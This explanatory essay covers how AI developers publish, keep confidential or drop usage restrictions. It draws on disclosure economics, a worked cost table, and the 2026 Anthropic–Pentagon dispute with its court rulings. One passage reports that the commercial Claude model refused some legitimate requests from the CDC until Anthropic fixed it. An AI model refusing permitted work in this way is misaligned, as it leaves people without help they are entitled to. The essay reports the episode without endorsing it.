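# Do AI companies pay for publishing their usage restrictions? Effects on company behaviour and public trust

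## What AI usage restrictions are and who gets to see them

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to general-purpose systems like GPT and Claude. The same model can draft a lease, write malware or sort through a stranger's messages, and most developers forbid some of its possible uses. A usage restriction is a developer's rule that forbids or limits a use of its model. Developers list their restrictions in a usage policy, a usually public document that many companies call an acceptable use policy. They make the policy binding by writing it into their terms of service or, where they offer the model itself for download, into its licence.

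The policies differ widely. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven banned surveillance. All 30 banned illegal content, so a specific restriction matters most where it goes further than the law. A ban on surveillance does so because governments can legally do a fair amount of it.

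In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped buying from the company. Both limits were red lines, which are restrictions a developer says it will not waive for any customer. The dispute raised the question of whether publishing such limits hurts or helps any developer that does so.

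### Where a restriction can sit

A developer that wants to keep its model from being used for mass surveillance can ban that use in its public usage policy or a negotiated contract, train the model to refuse, or add filters and monitoring around the model. Many developers use several of these methods, and outsiders can see much more of some than others.

The usage policy is the easiest to inspect. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version on 8 October, effective 12 November, mostly to clarify existing rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", whether through their location, biometrics, online activities, communications or associations. The ban also covers analysing data collected earlier and building tools for such surveillance. The policy still allows anonymised analysis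 and fraud screening that an account holder has agreed to. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives further examples of prohibited uses for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One example is monitoring people's online behaviour without notice or consent.

The surveillance section of Anthropic's public policy forbids ordinary customers to track even one person, and it does not contain the word "mass". This is a different and much wider rule than the red line on mass surveillance in the company's military terms, which it defended against the Pentagon.

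A contract binds a single customer, and outsiders see only what the parties release. OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Two days later, after a public backlash, OpenAI added a sentence that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that OpenAI released neither the full text nor the type of contract. She argues that outsiders need both to judge whether the red lines are enforceable, and The Intercept (2026) told its readers not to expect any proof.

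The public usually doesn't get even a few published extracts. Some developers release a model without a usage policy, then agree on custom restrictions with commercial customers. Klyman notes that the developer and its customers then know which uses are permitted, while regulators and the public may believe there are no limits.

Developers can also build restrictions into the model itself through training. They can filter some kinds of material out of the training data, then make refusals more likely with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The model may then refuse a user who asks for a secret file on a neighbour. Anyone with access can test for this by asking, but they cannot tell from the answer what rule is behind the refusal, or whether another customer has a version of the model that complies.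 Training is also rather poorly suited to enforcing a surveillance ban, because acceptable and forbidden requests may look the same. For example, matching a list of names to a list of transactions is acceptable when the account holders have agreed to fraud checks and forbidden when they have not.

Filters and monitoring operate while customers use the model. A classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into permitted and forbidden, can block an exchange immediately, and staff can review suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it may warn users, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. OpenAI says its Pentagon system runs only in the cloud, where the company can update its classifiers and check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, with security-cleared employees involved.

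Tillipman considers this technical layer perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal. A filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a contract dispute may take months or years to settle. The public also sees this layer least. A blocked user learns only that the filter blocked one use, not how it is set, and outside researchers cannot reach users on a classified network. Restrictions on surveillance are also awkward to enforce because, as Klyman observes, a developer that enforces its policy closely has to watch its own users. Developers that publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, mostly cannot do this, because customers run the model on their own machines.

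The layers can also conflict. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in its contracts for AI services. This term lets the buyer use the model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. He also told the department to use models free from usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a developer's filter blocks a lawful request. She reads the memo as treating the filter as an obstacle too.

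### The rule, the exceptions and the record

AI companies normally publish their usage rules. They also publish some of their enforcement record, but very little about the exceptions they have granted to particular customers.

Anthropic is an example of this pattern, though it is more open than most companies. Its usage policy allows it to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as of December 2025, lists what the company weighs: the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The one example it gives is that selected agencies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, while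 the bans on domestic surveillance, weapons design and disinformation still apply.

The public therefore knows that exceptions exist, how Anthropic decides on them and what one might be, but the page does not name any customers or reproduce any contracts. This matters especially to people outside the United States, because foreign intelligence analysis may well involve their data and they cannot learn from the page which agencies have permission.

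*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, five of which concern usage policies. All 13 companies got the points for stating who may use their models and for what. The other three items covered enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences. Only Anthropic scored on all three. Meta scored on none, and six companies, including OpenAI and xAI, scored on just one. So at least seven of the 13 did not disclose how they enforce their rules, how often they do, or both.

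None of those five items covers exceptions for individual customers. The closest item, in another part of the index, covers a developer's five largest government contracts. It belongs to a group of items on the model's impact, where companies disclosed 29% of what Wan and colleagues looked for, compared with 69% for usage policies. Enforcement statistics would not fill this gap, because a total number of banned accounts cannot show whether a particular agency kept to its terms.

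Disclosing a restriction on AI use is different from disclosing that AI was used. Anthropic requires the second kind of disclosure when it has customers tell people that AI helped produce the medical or legal advice they receive.

### What a company can do when a customer objects

Customers do object to usage restrictions. Before the Pentagon dispute, Gizmodo cited a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's surveillance rules had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A company whose customers object can publish the limit and stand by it, keep it in a confidential contract, word it vaguely, or drop it. Companies have tried all four, sometimes in combination.

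A developer can enforce a limit that only it and the customer know about, while a public limit can be too vague for readers to be sure what it rules out. Tillipman makes this second criticism of the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract. If an analyst gave the system a broad task and it produced information about particular Americans along the way, the Pentagon could argue, without a definition of domestic surveillance, that this was incidental and so permitted. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" adds to the uncertainty, because the government is the first to interpret those laws. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* said the company's claim to have prevented mass surveillance appeared "misleading at best". OpenAI rejects this, arguing that the contract refers to the laws as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it, and that its technical controls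 make its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's were.

Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* cites February 2026 reporting that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions.

Opacity means keeping restrictions, their exceptions or their enforcement from the public through silence, vague wording or confidentiality, including confidential contracts. Opaque restrictions can still be effective. A secret ban with a working filter may prevent more surveillance than a published ban that nobody enforces, though the public cannot tell which kind it has.

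### Lost sales and penalties

One way a restriction can cost its owner money is by losing sales to buyers who dislike it. Klyman suggests that cautious company lawyers may recommend a model with fewer conditions. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats such lost sales as ordinary business, since usage restrictions are extremely common and a buyer who dislikes one contract can find another.

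A penalty is a harm to the company beyond the lost sale, such as a government-wide ban, a lawsuit or a boycott. The Pentagon took its business to OpenAI and also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes it from defence work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also appeared to threaten to bar military suppliers from any commercial relations with Anthropic. Chatham House called this a potential death sentence for any company that depends on Amazon's cloud storage and Nvidia's chips.

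The difference between lost sales and penalties matters because secrecy does little to prevent a lost sale. The buyer reads the restriction in the draft contract whether or not it is public, so the loss comes from having the limit. Secrecy can do more to prevent penalties, because consumers cannot boycott a company over a position they have never heard of, and officials may react more harshly to a refusal that embarrasses them in public. The loss of Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, is therefore weak evidence that publication hurts. Stronger evidence would be a penalty beyond the lost contract that a quieter company with the same limit would have avoided.

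### The two claims

On one view, publishing usage limits invites punishment and so leads companies to disclose less. In Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management at Northeastern University, called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk an unprecedented penalty for an American company. She warned that others "may hesitate to develop safety or ethical guardrails" if these could shut them out of government markets. In its strongest form, the argument is that a government can inflict losses far larger than the contract in dispute, and that executives at other developers who see this happen will avoid public refusals that officials could react to.

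Sanders was discussing building guardrails, not publishing them. Her warning supports a prediction of secrecy only if a company can keep its limit and escape punishment by staying quiet about it. If the government objects to the limit itself, staying quiet won't protect the company, and it will drop the limit instead.

On the other view, published limits earn trust and let outsiders hold companies to account. Wan and colleagues call transparency about AI companies' practices "an essential public good", necessary for corporate governance, for reducing harm and for competition. By the same argument, journalists, customers and legislators can only hold a company to a usage restriction they can read. Just Security adds that if developers abandon their stated limits as soon as a powerful customer objects, those limits will turn out to have been "marketing slogans", and the companies' later claims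 about governing themselves will lose credibility too. If a company keeps a limit under such pressure and visibly loses something by doing so, people have a reason to believe the next one.

This argument also assumes that outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its word, which is doubtful for surveillance. Just Security itself concedes that once a model is part of classified military work, even the company that built it has no practical way to check that the military is using it lawfully.

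## When a company gains by stating its limits and when it gains by silence

The two claims differ on what a company loses by saying nothing. Economists have studied this since about 1980 in research on voluntary disclosure, which means publishing information that no law requires. Most of their work concerns product quality and share prices. Everyone prefers higher quality, but some readers of a usage policy want more restrictions and others want fewer.

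### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. Likewise, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, he does best to state the true number, and only a seller with an empty box loses nothing by staying silent.

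Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's slides for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, readers will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, which leads the next group to reveal theirs, and so on down to the bottom.

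In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about his product. The buyer's best strategy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. By this reasoning, a reader should assume that 23 of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison allow surveillance, because their policies did not ban it.

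The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, statements are true and easy to check, and the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Usage restrictions fall between the two, because anyone can read a policy and see that it bans tracking people without consent, but hardly anyone can confirm that the developer enforces the ban.

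Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better. Someone reading a usage policy with dozens of rules is closer to this position, so a developer has reason to advertise the rules its audience will like most.

### What a cost of disclosure changes

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. Verrecchia's survey *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) describes his 1983 model, in which a firm pays a fixed cost whenever it reveals its information. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the harm competitors can do with the information.

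The simplest case has firms with quality *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a disclosure cost *c* below one half. Suppose that firms below some threshold *t* stay silent. Buyers cannot tell the silent firms apart, so they value each one at the group's average, *t*/2. A firm that discloses receives its true quality less the cost, *x* − *c*. The firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

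*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

Only firms with quality above 2*c* disclose, where *c* is the cost of disclosing. If the cost is 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent and buyers value them at 0.1. A firm of quality 0.15 does the same because disclosing would leave it with 0.05, less than the 0.1 it gets by staying silent. At a cost of 0.2 the threshold rises to 0.4, and at 0.5 or above no firm discloses, as Suijs (1999) also notes in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

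In this case, buyers still mark down a silent firm, valuing it at 0.1 when the average firm is worth 0.5. But they no longer assume the worst, so a firm of quality 0.02 gains from being grouped with slightly better firms that find disclosure too expensive. If penalties raise the cost of publishing usage restrictions, this argument predicts that silence will become more common and less damaging to the firms that choose it.

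Firms as a group get nothing back for the cost of disclosure. If none disclosed, buyers would value every firm at 0.5. When disclosure costs 0.1, four-fifths of firms pay for it, and the average firm is left with 0.42. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. AI developers might similarly gain if they all left their limits unpublished, though their customers would know less.

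Silence also does less harm when a firm may have nothing to reveal. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith's slides describe, some managers have no private information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes no ban on surveillance, outsiders can't tell whether it allows surveillance, has never considered it, or bans it in private contracts.

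### Two audiences that want opposite things

All these arguments assume that readers agree on what counts as good news. A ban on domestic surveillance is good news to a customer worried about privacy but bad news to an agency that wants to do the surveillance. If the company says nothing, the customer's worst suspicion is that there is no ban, while the agency's is that a hidden ban will surface in the middle of an operation.

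*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses this kind of problem for claims that a speaker can make without direct penalty and that nobody can verify. It compares what the speaker can credibly tell each audience in private with what the speaker can credibly tell both at once. Applied to AI, the argument implies that any developer would privately tell civilian customers that it bans surveillance and a defence buyer that it is flexible, so neither audience would learn anything.

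Civilian and military customers both hear a developer's public statements, so it has to tell them the same story. Suppose a developer with a real ban gains 5 from civilian customers who believe in it and loses 3 in defence business. It does best to tell the truth. Another developer has no ban and does more defence work. It would gain 2 from civilians and lose 6 from the military by pretending to have a ban, so it tells the truth as well. Both audiences can believe what they hear, because lying would lose each developer more with one audience than it gained with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It breaks down if the first developer's defence loss rises from 3 to 8, since that developer would then rather hide its ban, and people would learn nothing from a public statement that there is no ban.

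A second audience can also prevent honest communication that would work in private. In one of Farrell and Gibbons' examples, a firm could speak honestly to investors if a potential competitor were not listening. If the firm worries more about the competitor than about raising money, neither the investors nor the competitor can learn anything from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons suspect that fully public treaty talks would also produce only "vacuous posturing". A developer and a government agency that negotiate over surveillance in front of the press may have a similar problem, even if they could have reached an understanding in private.

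Sometimes a speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, so if the boss announces the winner, the loser leaves. An AI developer is in a similar position if civilian customers and defence buyers will both stay with it while they are unsure of its limits. If both assume the worst when the limits are unclear, vagueness may lose it both groups.

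Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left reputation out of their analysis. A usage policy is also more than cheap talk, because it becomes part of the terms customers accept. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, offers some experimental support for the general idea. In a laboratory version of such a game, they found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how the sender communicated with the first.

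#### When one of the audiences can punish

In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Suijs extends, a firm has private information about its own value. The financial market rewards good news, but an opponent, such as a competitor, will act against the firm if it believes the firm's value is above a certain level. To apply this to AI, one can treat "value" as the strictness of a developer's limits, the market as customers who like strict limits, and the opponent as a government that punishes developers it considers too strict.

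If disclosure can harm a firm only by provoking its opponent, full disclosure is always one possible outcome. Sometimes another is possible, in which the firm conceals both bad and moderately good news. A firm whose news is just good enough to provoke the opponent stays silent to avoid an attack, while a firm with excellent news discloses it and accepts the damage. This works only if firms with bad news also stay silent, because otherwise the opponent would know that every silent firm was worth attacking.

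Suijs adds Verrecchia's fixed disclosure cost and finds that every firm can then stay silent. His example again spreads firms' values evenly between 0 and 1 and sets the disclosure cost at 0.1. The opponent acts against any firm it believes to be worth 0.6 or more, which costs the firm 0.5. If every firm is silent, the market values each at 0.5 and the opponent does not act. A firm worth just under 0.6 could disclose without provoking the opponent, but the disclosure cost would leave it with slightly less than 0.5. The best firm, worth 1, would be left with 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. No firm gains by disclosing, although four-fifths of them would disclose if there were no opponent.

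This model is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that punishment makes firms less open. It shows that the threat of punishment can silence even firms that the opponent would never have acted against. But the opponent in the model knows only what the firm reveals and what its silence suggests, whereas an agency negotiating a contract has already read the developer's terms.

### Publish, keep quiet or drop the limit

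None of these papers compares all the choices of a developer with an unpopular restriction. The following comparison is an original illustration with made-up numbers, which measure cost in arbitrary units. It uses six quantities:

- *R* is the cost of holding the restriction at all, whether or not the public knows about it. It includes lost sales and any penalty that a quiet refusal would also have brought.
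- *P* is the extra cost of the restriction being public.
- *T* is the gain in trust from publishing it.
- *q* is the chance that a confidential restriction leaks.
- *H* is the extra loss if it does leak, because people learn that the company hid it.
- *D* is the cost of dropping the restriction, such as the departure of staff and customers who cared about it.

Publishing a restriction costs the company *R* + *P* − *T*, where *R* is the cost of keeping the restriction in place, *P* is the cost of publicity and *T* is the gain in trust. Keeping the restriction confidential has an expected cost of *R* + *q*(*P* + *H*), where *q* is the probability of a leak and *H* is the cost of being embarrassed by the concealment. This formula omits *T* because a leak doesn't bring the gain in trust. Dropping the restriction costs *D*.

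Publishing is cheaper than confidentiality when *R* + *P* − *T* is less than *R* + *q*(*P* + *H*). *R* cancels out, and the condition becomes:

*T* + *qH* > (1 − *q*)*P*.

The left side is the trust gained plus the expected embarrassment avoided. The right side is the loss from publicity multiplied by the chance that the limits would have stayed secret. The table gives four cases, all with *P* = 10, *H* = 4 and *D* = 12.

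| Case | *R* | *q* | *T* | Publish | Keep confidential | Drop | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0.2 | 3 | 13 | 8.8 | 12 | Keep confidential |
| Leaks likely | 6 | 0.8 | 3 | 13 | 17.2 | 12 | Drop |
| Leaks likely, more trust | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 17.2 | 12 | Publish |
| Restriction itself costly | 12 | 0.2 | 3 | 19 | 14.8 | 12 | Drop |

At the starting point, the company keeps its limit but doesn't publish it. If the chance of a leak rises to 0.8, secrecy costs the most, and the company drops the limit because that costs 12, while publishing it costs 13. The company makes this switch once the leak probability passes about 0.43. If the trust gain is 5, it publishes the limit instead once the probability passes about 0.36. Journalists and whistleblowers who make secrets harder to keep may therefore lead companies to publish their limits or to drop them,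 depending on how much the public rewards a company for having them.

Leaks may also encourage secrecy indirectly. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022), in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, model a manager who can disclose information to investors or withhold it and risk a leak. Investors learn from a leak that the manager withheld information, which causes the kind of damage *H* represents. More frequent leaks therefore encourage disclosure. But they also make investors more trusting when nothing leaks, because a firm with something to hide would more likely have been caught, and this trust makes a successful secret more valuable. Ebert and colleagues find that more leaks reduce disclosure while leaks are rare and increase it once they are common enough. The comparison in the table includes only the simpler effect, in which every increase in *q* makes secrecy less attractive.

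### Punishing a restriction and punishing its publication

The last row of the table differs from the first only in *R*, which has doubled. The difference in cost between publishing and confidentiality is 4.2 in both rows. A higher *R* adds the same amount to the cost of both ways of keeping the limit, so it gives the company no reason to prefer secrecy. If the other numbers keep their starting values, the company drops its limit once *R* passes 9.2.

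Unlike a penalty for the restriction itself, which pushes companies to abandon it, a penalty for publication (*P*) pushes them towards secrecy. If *P* doubles to 20 while everything else stays at the starting point, publishing the limit costs the company 23 and keeping it confidential costs 10.8, so the company still keeps the limit but has more reason to hide it. If *P* falls below 4.75, the company publishes.

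The exception is when the penalty for publicity is extreme. A secret limit can leak, so part of *P* falls on the quiet company too. With a leak probability of 0.2, keeping the limit secret becomes worse for the company than dropping it once *P* passes 26. A government that can threaten a company's survival might therefore make it give up a limit even if officials object only to the publicity.

The "any lawful use" term that Hegseth ordered for Pentagon contracts is a cost of the first kind, because a developer that bans surveillance cannot sign without giving up the ban for that customer, whether the ban is public or confidential. The supply chain risk designation is harder to classify. It belongs in *R* if the Pentagon would have imposed it on a developer that refused the same uses quietly, and in *P* if the public refusal provoked it. The courts' findings on the government's reasons in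 Anthropic's case bear directly on this question.

A company would bear part of the cost of a dispute even if it kept its limit confidential. In the starting case, publishing costs the company 13 after the gain in trust, but 6 of that would arise even with a confidential limit that never leaked. This part is easy to mistake for a cost of openness because only public disputes attract attention.

### What each claim predicts

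If publishing limits invites punishment and so makes developers less open, a developer that announces a restriction would suffer more than one that quietly holds the same restriction. After a highly visible punishment, other developers would still refuse the disputed use in their contracts and filters, but their public policies would become shorter or vaguer. Developers with the most government business would change first. Firms may already behave this way when they practise greenhushing, which means holding environmental commitments but deliberately not publicising them.

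If officials are punishing the restriction itself, quiet refusal should be no safer than public refusal. We would then expect companies to remove the restrictions from their contracts and filters as well as from their published policies.

When a developer removes a limit from its usage policy, outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether the developer has dropped the limit or still enforces it without saying so. Finding out takes a leaked contract, a statement from a customer or a test of the AI model. A vaguer policy is therefore weak evidence of secrecy unless something else shows that the limit survives.

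If publishing limits earns trust, *T* should be measurable. Some customers should choose a developer because of its published limits, and some employees should join or stay for the same reason. People who learn of the limits should trust the company more than people who do not. The gain should also be larger when the company has visibly suffered for its position, because, as Farrell and Gibbons argue, a statement is more believable when it hurts the speaker with another audience. *P* and *T* may therefore rise together. When a government punishes a company for a public refusal, it increases the company's losses but also makes the refusal more convincing. A buycott, in which people buy from a firm to reward its stance, could then recover part of the loss.

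Accountability is separate from trust. It helps outsiders but mostly burdens the company, so it belongs in *P*. Publishing limits can therefore benefit the public even when it hurts the developer. Developers would then publish less than the public would like, and voluntary disclosure would not correct this. Suijs similarly takes the existence of mandatory disclosure rules to suggest that firms in general have reasons to withhold information.

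The two claims are compatible because each correctly describes one effect of publication. At the starting point in the table, publication earns the company trust worth 3 and costs it 10.

### What the comparison leaves out

The calculation assumes that the company makes the decision only once. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, deliberately choosing the conditions most favourable to concealment. AI developers, however, deal with the same agencies and customers year after year. Verrecchia cites work published by Phillip Stocken in 2000, in which concern for reputation may be enough to make a manager reveal everything. If a developer drops one limit under pressure, people may take its remaining limits less seriously and the next customer may push harder, so the true loss from dropping it could be well above 12. For the government, a punishment that would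 not be worth carrying out against one company alone may be worthwhile if several others are watching.

The comparison also holds competitors' behaviour fixed. *R* is high if another developer will accept the terms that this one refuses, and much lower if none will, since the buyer must then negotiate or go without. A published limit earns less trust when every competitor has the same one. Suijs et al. (2019) studied firms that can prevent stricter regulation by disclosing voluntarily, and found that in many cases this works only if some firms disclose and others do not. Each firm may then wait for another to disclose, which they suggest may be an important reason why self-regulation fails. AI developers have a similar reason to wait, because all of them benefit if one company's public refusal persuades the government to accept a limit.

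Verrecchia warns that results in this field depend heavily on the assumptions. More competition leads to more disclosure in some models and less in others, depending on whether the competitor is already in the market or only thinking of entering it. The numbers in the table can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how large any of these costs is for a real developer.

Finally, the comparison assumes that dropping a limit has a finite cost, but *D* has no finite value for a developer that is sincere about a red line. Such a developer can only publish the limit or keep it confidential. In the last row of the table, it would keep the limit confidential at a cost of 14.8 instead of dropping it at 12. If its executives also thought it dishonest to hide the limit from the people it affects, they would publish it at a cost of 19.

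## Whether the US government punished Anthropic's restrictions or their publication

Two federal courts disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic in 2026. A district judge in California found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, while an appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

### Two years of accepted limits

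The most detailed public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

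The Pentagon did not treat these two bans as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret projects. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the civilian government's purchasing, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon contract followed in July, and in August Anthropic and GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Apart from the later argument over the bans, Anthropic's government customers gave it only positive feedback. The feedback was about Claude's performance, but the restrictions evidently did not put these customers off.

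The bans on Claude Gov were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Restrictions that a developer trains into a model can cause more trouble. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still brought up the episode repeatedly.

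### From private talks to public argument

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

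Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo of 9 January turned the demand on Anthropic into a rule for all the Pentagon's AI contracts. In 2026, GSA also proposed an AI procurement clause for civilian agencies, which would extend the same demand to them if it were like the Pentagon's.

By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. News reports described the contract talks, citing unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

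Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

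Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

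### The orders and the written reasons

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day.

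The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

In his memo, Michael described how Anthropic went from a difficult negotiating partner to a security threat. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role" in operations. According to the memo, Anthropic then began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" while private talks were still under way, and finally its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

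This last complaint concerned a comment by an Anthropic executive to Palantir, a military software contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to Lin's order, Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to that use.

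Only one of Michael's four complaints in the memo is about publicity. Two are about what Anthropic wanted in its contract, and one is about a private conversation. The memo therefore partly supports both explanations of the penalty.

### Judge Lin's finding that publicity was the cause

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review some supply chain designations, but that it generally cannot be the first court to hear other federal claims. Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California, where Lin provisionally blocked the orders on 26 March.

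Her August ruling for Anthropic rested partly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to retaliate against protected speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without those statements, not just that it could have.

The government argued that if Anthropic had refused the term privately, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk". Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years, and officials acted only once his company refused to remove its restrictions. They also kept negotiating after he spoke out, and said they would not have done so if his speech had been the problem.

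Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's bans had been in place for two years, during which the government gave the company high security clearances and consistently praised it, and the private talks over the bans had stayed respectful. She found nothing in the record that mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. Officials attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in the orders, which they announced on social media before the formal process began. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to "make a public example" of the company.

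She saw the continued negotiations as further evidence of retaliation. Michael was close to a deal in private while Hegseth and the president were punishing the company in public, and the record suggested that the government would have signed quietly after making its point. She took this to mean that officials objected to the publicity but could have accepted Anthropic's negotiating position.

The best evidence for the government is the ultimatum of 24 February. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the contract term. He did not ask the company to stop talking to the press. Lin answered that the dispute had already been public for weeks. She also cited a later court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. She took this as a concession that accepting the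 terms would not have prevented the designation. That inference is open to doubt, because government lawyers made the argument months after Hegseth had offered to accept a signature.

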